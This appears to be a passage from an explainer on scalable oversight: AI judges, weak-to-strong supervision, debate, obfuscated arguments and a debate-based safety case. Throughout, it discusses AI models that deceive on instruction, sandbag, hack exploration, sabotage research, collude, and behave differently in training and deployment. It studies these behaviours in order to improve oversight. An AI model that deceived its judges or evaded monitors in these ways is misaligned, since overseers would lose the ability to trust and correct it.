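All the Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive. The researchers could not train them to deceive because many were available only through their developers' services. The ratings therefore measure how well models deceive on request, and a trained red-team model might do much better.

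### A fixed judge and a changing agent

A sensible check before relying on a forecast for superhuman systems is whether a judge's error rate stays the same from one version of an agent to the next. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested this on 35 published entries to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. All the entries used the same simple program to let a language model work on code. Li compared 20 pairs of versions, such as an agent before and after a model upgrade, on 250 problems. Three AI judges decided whether each fix was correct, and the software's own tests supplied the reference answers.

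The judges' error rates often changed with the agent. In 32 of the 60 combinations of a judge and a pair of agent versions, this change detectably affected the comparison between the versions. Eight times, a judge's verdicts indicated a clear upgrade that the tests could not establish. Yet the judges ranked the agents fairly well overall, and their rankings had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with the ranking from the tests. A judge that ranks many agents well may still misjudge whether the latest version is better than the previous one.

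Judges also approved a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable agents, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and mistaken approvals. It used the same 250 problems, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds for other kinds of work.

A likely explanation is that stronger agents make mistakes that are harder to see. But the tests sometimes reject good fixes. If the tests wrongly rejected more fixes from stronger agents, judges who correctly accepted those fixes would appear to make more mistakes. An independent review by people could settle this, but nobody has completed one yet.

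Li shows why correcting for a judge's errors using error rates measured on the old version can make the estimate of improvement less accurate. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct fixes from either version, but 20% of the old version's faulty fixes and 30% of the new version's, because the new faults are subtler. The old version succeeds on 50% of problems and the new one on 54%. The judge approves 55% of the old version's fixes and 62.4% of the new version's, so a 4-point improvement looks like 7.4 points.

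The usual correction subtracts the rate of mistaken approvals and divides by the difference between the two approval rates. With the old version's error rates, the new version's corrected score is

(62.4% − 20%) / (90% − 20%) ≈ 60.6%.

After the correction, the improvement appears to be 10.6 points. Before it, the judge's general inaccuracy made the versions look more alike, which offset some of the bias towards the new version. The correction removes this offsetting effect and magnifies the bias. On the coding problems, Li found that correcting with the old version's error rates increased the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points, although some of that was probably sampling noise, which the correction also magnifies.

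Regularly retesting the judge on the same set of old, labelled outputs wouldn't reveal the problem either, because that detects changes in the judge, and here the judge stayed the same while the work it evaluated changed. These changes were also small compared with the step from today's models to superhuman ones. A protocol with a good critic might be more stable than a lone AI judge reading a fix, but experimenters would have to show that.

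### Weak models in place of human supervisors

Weak-to-strong experiments imitate the problem of overseeing superhuman systems more directly, but Burns and colleagues concede that the experiments differ from it in ways that could make the results too optimistic.

A superhuman model, having read so much human writing, may imitate human errors more easily than today's students imitate the errors of weak models. It might then do about as badly as the students that were told their teacher's opinion, because it could work out its supervisor's opinion itself.

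The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The students' pretraining data included examples of people doing the tasks well, such as human answers to many kinds of questions, so the teacher's labels only had to elicit what the students had already learned. No one will have written superhuman answers for a future model to train on. It may infer superhuman knowledge from other data, but this could be harder to elicit with weak labels.

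The image experiment that Burns and colleagues ran with AlexNet partly tests for leakage. The two stronger vision models had learned from images without labels, so they had not seen the correct categories. They still recovered about half of the gap, which suggests that leakage doesn't fully explain the success of weak supervision. But people are good at recognising objects in photographs, so the result doesn't cover knowledge that people lack.

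Experimenters could make the errors more realistic by training strong models on labels from people who find a task too hard, such as the non-experts who attempted GPQA. If PGR were much lower with these labels than with equally accurate labels from a small model, the published figures would be a poor guide to human supervision. Leakage is harder to remove, because experimenters would have to train a large model from scratch without human answers on some subject. Even then, they could only test models up to roughly the level where human experts can still check the answers.

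### Testing every new model

Shlegeris and Greenblatt respond to all these problems by arguing that developers should repeat the adversarial test on each new model instead of extrapolating from weaker ones. If the protocol stops working for next year's model, next year's test should reveal this before deployment. Li's results support at least part of that advice, because old error rates were misleading even for a new version of the same agent. Li recommends labelling fresh outputs from both versions.

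Repeated testing is expensive, however, and AI judges may not reduce the cost much. In Li's experiment, adding a judge's verdicts to 80 labelled tasks narrowed the margin of error by only 5%. A developer would need nearly as many reliable labels for every comparison as without a judge. Checking for hidden sabotage would probably take even more care than checking an ordinary software fix.

A local test also comes too late for some decisions. A company has to decide whether to train a more capable model before it can test that model. If training takes months and the model could already do damage inside the company, the developers need to forecast whether their oversight will hold, early enough to invent a better protocol if it won't. Rough trends like those Engels and his co-authors measured could help with planning, even if they are too unreliable to justify deployment.

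Local testing also requires some extrapolation. Developers have to trust the proxy failures, the red team and the test setting, and that trust may become harder to justify as models improve. A more capable model could be better at recognising tests and at hiding an attack from the red team, and experimenters will be able to check its work in fewer subjects.

This objection is serious, but it applies at least as strongly to forecasts from weaker models, which face the same problems and must also account for the jump in ability. The local test may be most useful as a condition for deployment. If developers can no longer find a subject in which to check the model, or the red team can no longer find known weaknesses, developers are warned that they have reached the limit of what they can learn from the test, whereas extrapolating a curve gives them no comparable warning.

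### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Theorists try to avoid both problems by designing a protocol that rewards honesty however capable the models are, as long as certain assumptions hold. This was the aim of the original theory of debate, in which one debater splits a difficult claim into smaller ones and the opponent disputes one of them. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. If the original claim is false, at least one of the smaller claims must be false, and the honest debater can point to it.

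In the 2020 post *Debate update*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how debate can fail because of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can present an argument with so many plausible steps that the honest debater can't find the mistake, despite knowing there is one. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where it is either.

For example, quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into a million ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false, but to win they would have to name a range that does contain one, and finding it could take longer than the age of the universe. A judge could run the quick test in this case, but many claims have no such test.

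Letting the honest debater say "one of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which" doesn't help, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and at most one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has at most a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw, so sound and unsound arguments look nearly the same.

Obfuscated arguments are a particular danger for anyone relying on measured trends. Most debate experiments used questions that a debater could settle with a quotation, a failed test or a fairly short argument. Debaters may also need considerable skill to construct a good obfuscated argument. Judge accuracy could therefore rise as debaters improve, then fall once they are skilled enough to use such arguments. Irving thinks that oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect the problem. He hopes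 for more experiments with human participants and for datasets that specifically test for obfuscated arguments.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a theoretical remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In this version of debate, one model, the *prover*, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns each a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. The prover then labels an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on one of the smaller claims.

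In the 1,000-step example, the estimator could give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. These estimates cast serious doubt on the conclusion even though the estimator hasn't found the mistake. To overturn that doubt, the prover needs information about the individual steps that the estimator lacks. A prover that also can't locate the mistake has no reliable way to do this.

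The remedy depends on *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the probability of the conclusion much. The example is not stable. If the estimator gave each step 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the conclusion would go from 37% to about 90%, even though nobody could tell those two estimates for a step apart. An honest prover therefore needs a different kind of argument, such as one with many independent pieces of evidence, so that the conclusion holds even if a few are wrong.

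Irving explains that the prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Otherwise, mathematicians could rewrite a problem so that it always had plenty of independent evidence, but the prover might be unable to answer the new questions. So the protocol covers only true claims for which the prover has a stable argument within its ability. Nobody knows how many important questions meet these conditions. Long chains of reasoning about a model's safety may often fail them, because one mistaken assumption can ruin the conclusion.

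Experimenters could use today's models to begin testing whether true conclusions have stable arguments. They could ask a strong model for arguments on questions with known answers, have another model estimate the probability of each step, then alter the estimates slightly and measure how much the conclusion changes. If true conclusions in some field rarely have stable arguments, that would be reason to doubt the protocol in that field. Applying the result to stronger models would still be an extrapolation, because they might find stable arguments that weaker ones missed.

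### A safety case based on debate

A theorem about debate doesn't by itself make a trained model honest. Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, connect the theory to deployment. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. It relies on debate, good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and guarantees that the model explores enough of the possible strategies in training. The authors identify the premises that further research would have to support, and some of the experiments already described bear on them:

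| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | Tests of whether the agent avoids strategies that would earn it more reward |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Red teams that train debaters to win with false claims, including obfuscated arguments |
| The agent does not become much less honest in use | Checks on fresh work during deployment, with continued training |
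| The setting can tolerate some errors | Estimates of the damage that one undetected error could do |

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Fine-tuning often recovers hidden abilities, but exploration hacking can defeat reinforcement learning. A debater might likewise never try an honest argument that would win. A high win rate doesn't rule this out, because two copies of the model could both be debating badly.

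Of the premises, judge accuracy and ASD come closest to testing the second. Elasky and colleagues say their experiment tests a narrower condition, whether debate gives a weak judge more accurate verdicts on tasks that a program can check. They also propose an audit before deployment of whether the critic is better than the judge at checking answers and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. This audit could reveal that a stronger model has stopped helping its judge, but it doesn't detect obfuscated arguments, which can defeat a skilled critic and a careful judge.

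Continued training supports the third premise by correcting a model that gradually becomes less honest. But it can correct only errors that a person or protocol detects, and in the sandbagging experiments a model could sometimes behave well in training and badly in deployment.

The fourth premise limits the argument to uses in which no single mistake is a disaster. Suppose an agent gives a dishonest answer once in 1,000 tasks and completes 10,000 tasks. A research team might survive the ten expected dishonest answers if each only wastes a week. But if one of them could lead the company to deploy a dangerous successor, a 0.1% rate would be far too high. Getting honest help with research may therefore be easier than safely delegating research decisions.

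### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to be catastrophic, disagree about how much this programme can achieve. They debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, shortly after Irving became chief scientist of a new organisation, Resolution. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records Yudkowsky's view that current human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superhuman systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement, and the two later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

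The strongest argument for Yudkowsky's pessimism holds even if every oversight experiment is sound. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that developers have to test their methods on systems too weak to overpower them, then rely on those methods with systems that are strong enough to do so. That change might matter more than any earlier one, and a failure with the stronger systems could leave nobody to correct it. He also argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate, which would defeat schemes that set one AI against another. Debate experiments with models too weak to coordinate can't rule out that stronger models would.

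His emphasis on institutions adds another difficulty. Even if a protocol could work, a company would have to implement it correctly, notice when an assumption failed, and stop in time, possibly while competitors continued. Local testing requires the same discipline, since someone has to repeat an expensive test for every model and act on a bad result.

A strong argument for Irving's view is that oversight need not depend on extrapolating from weak models to superhuman ones. In debate, the judge doesn't have to match the debaters, because an honest debater can expose a lie told by an equally able opponent. The theory specifies the conditions this requires, and researchers can study them one at a time. The discovery of obfuscated arguments is an example of this research making progress. It revealed a flaw in debate, and theorists responded with a protocol that fixes the flaw under stated conditions.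 The safety case also aims only for mostly honest research agents in settings that tolerate some mistakes, rather than perfect control of a superintelligence. Those agents could then help with the harder problem.

Much of this disagreement is about which conditions researchers can check in advance. Experiments with present models can provide evidence about whether questions in a field have stable arguments, because that depends largely on the field. But whether two debaters will collude, or a model will hold back during training, depends on the particular models. If prover-estimator debate failed in experiments with today's models, that would count heavily against Irving's programme. Success would be weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because his main objection concerns models with abilities that today's models lack.
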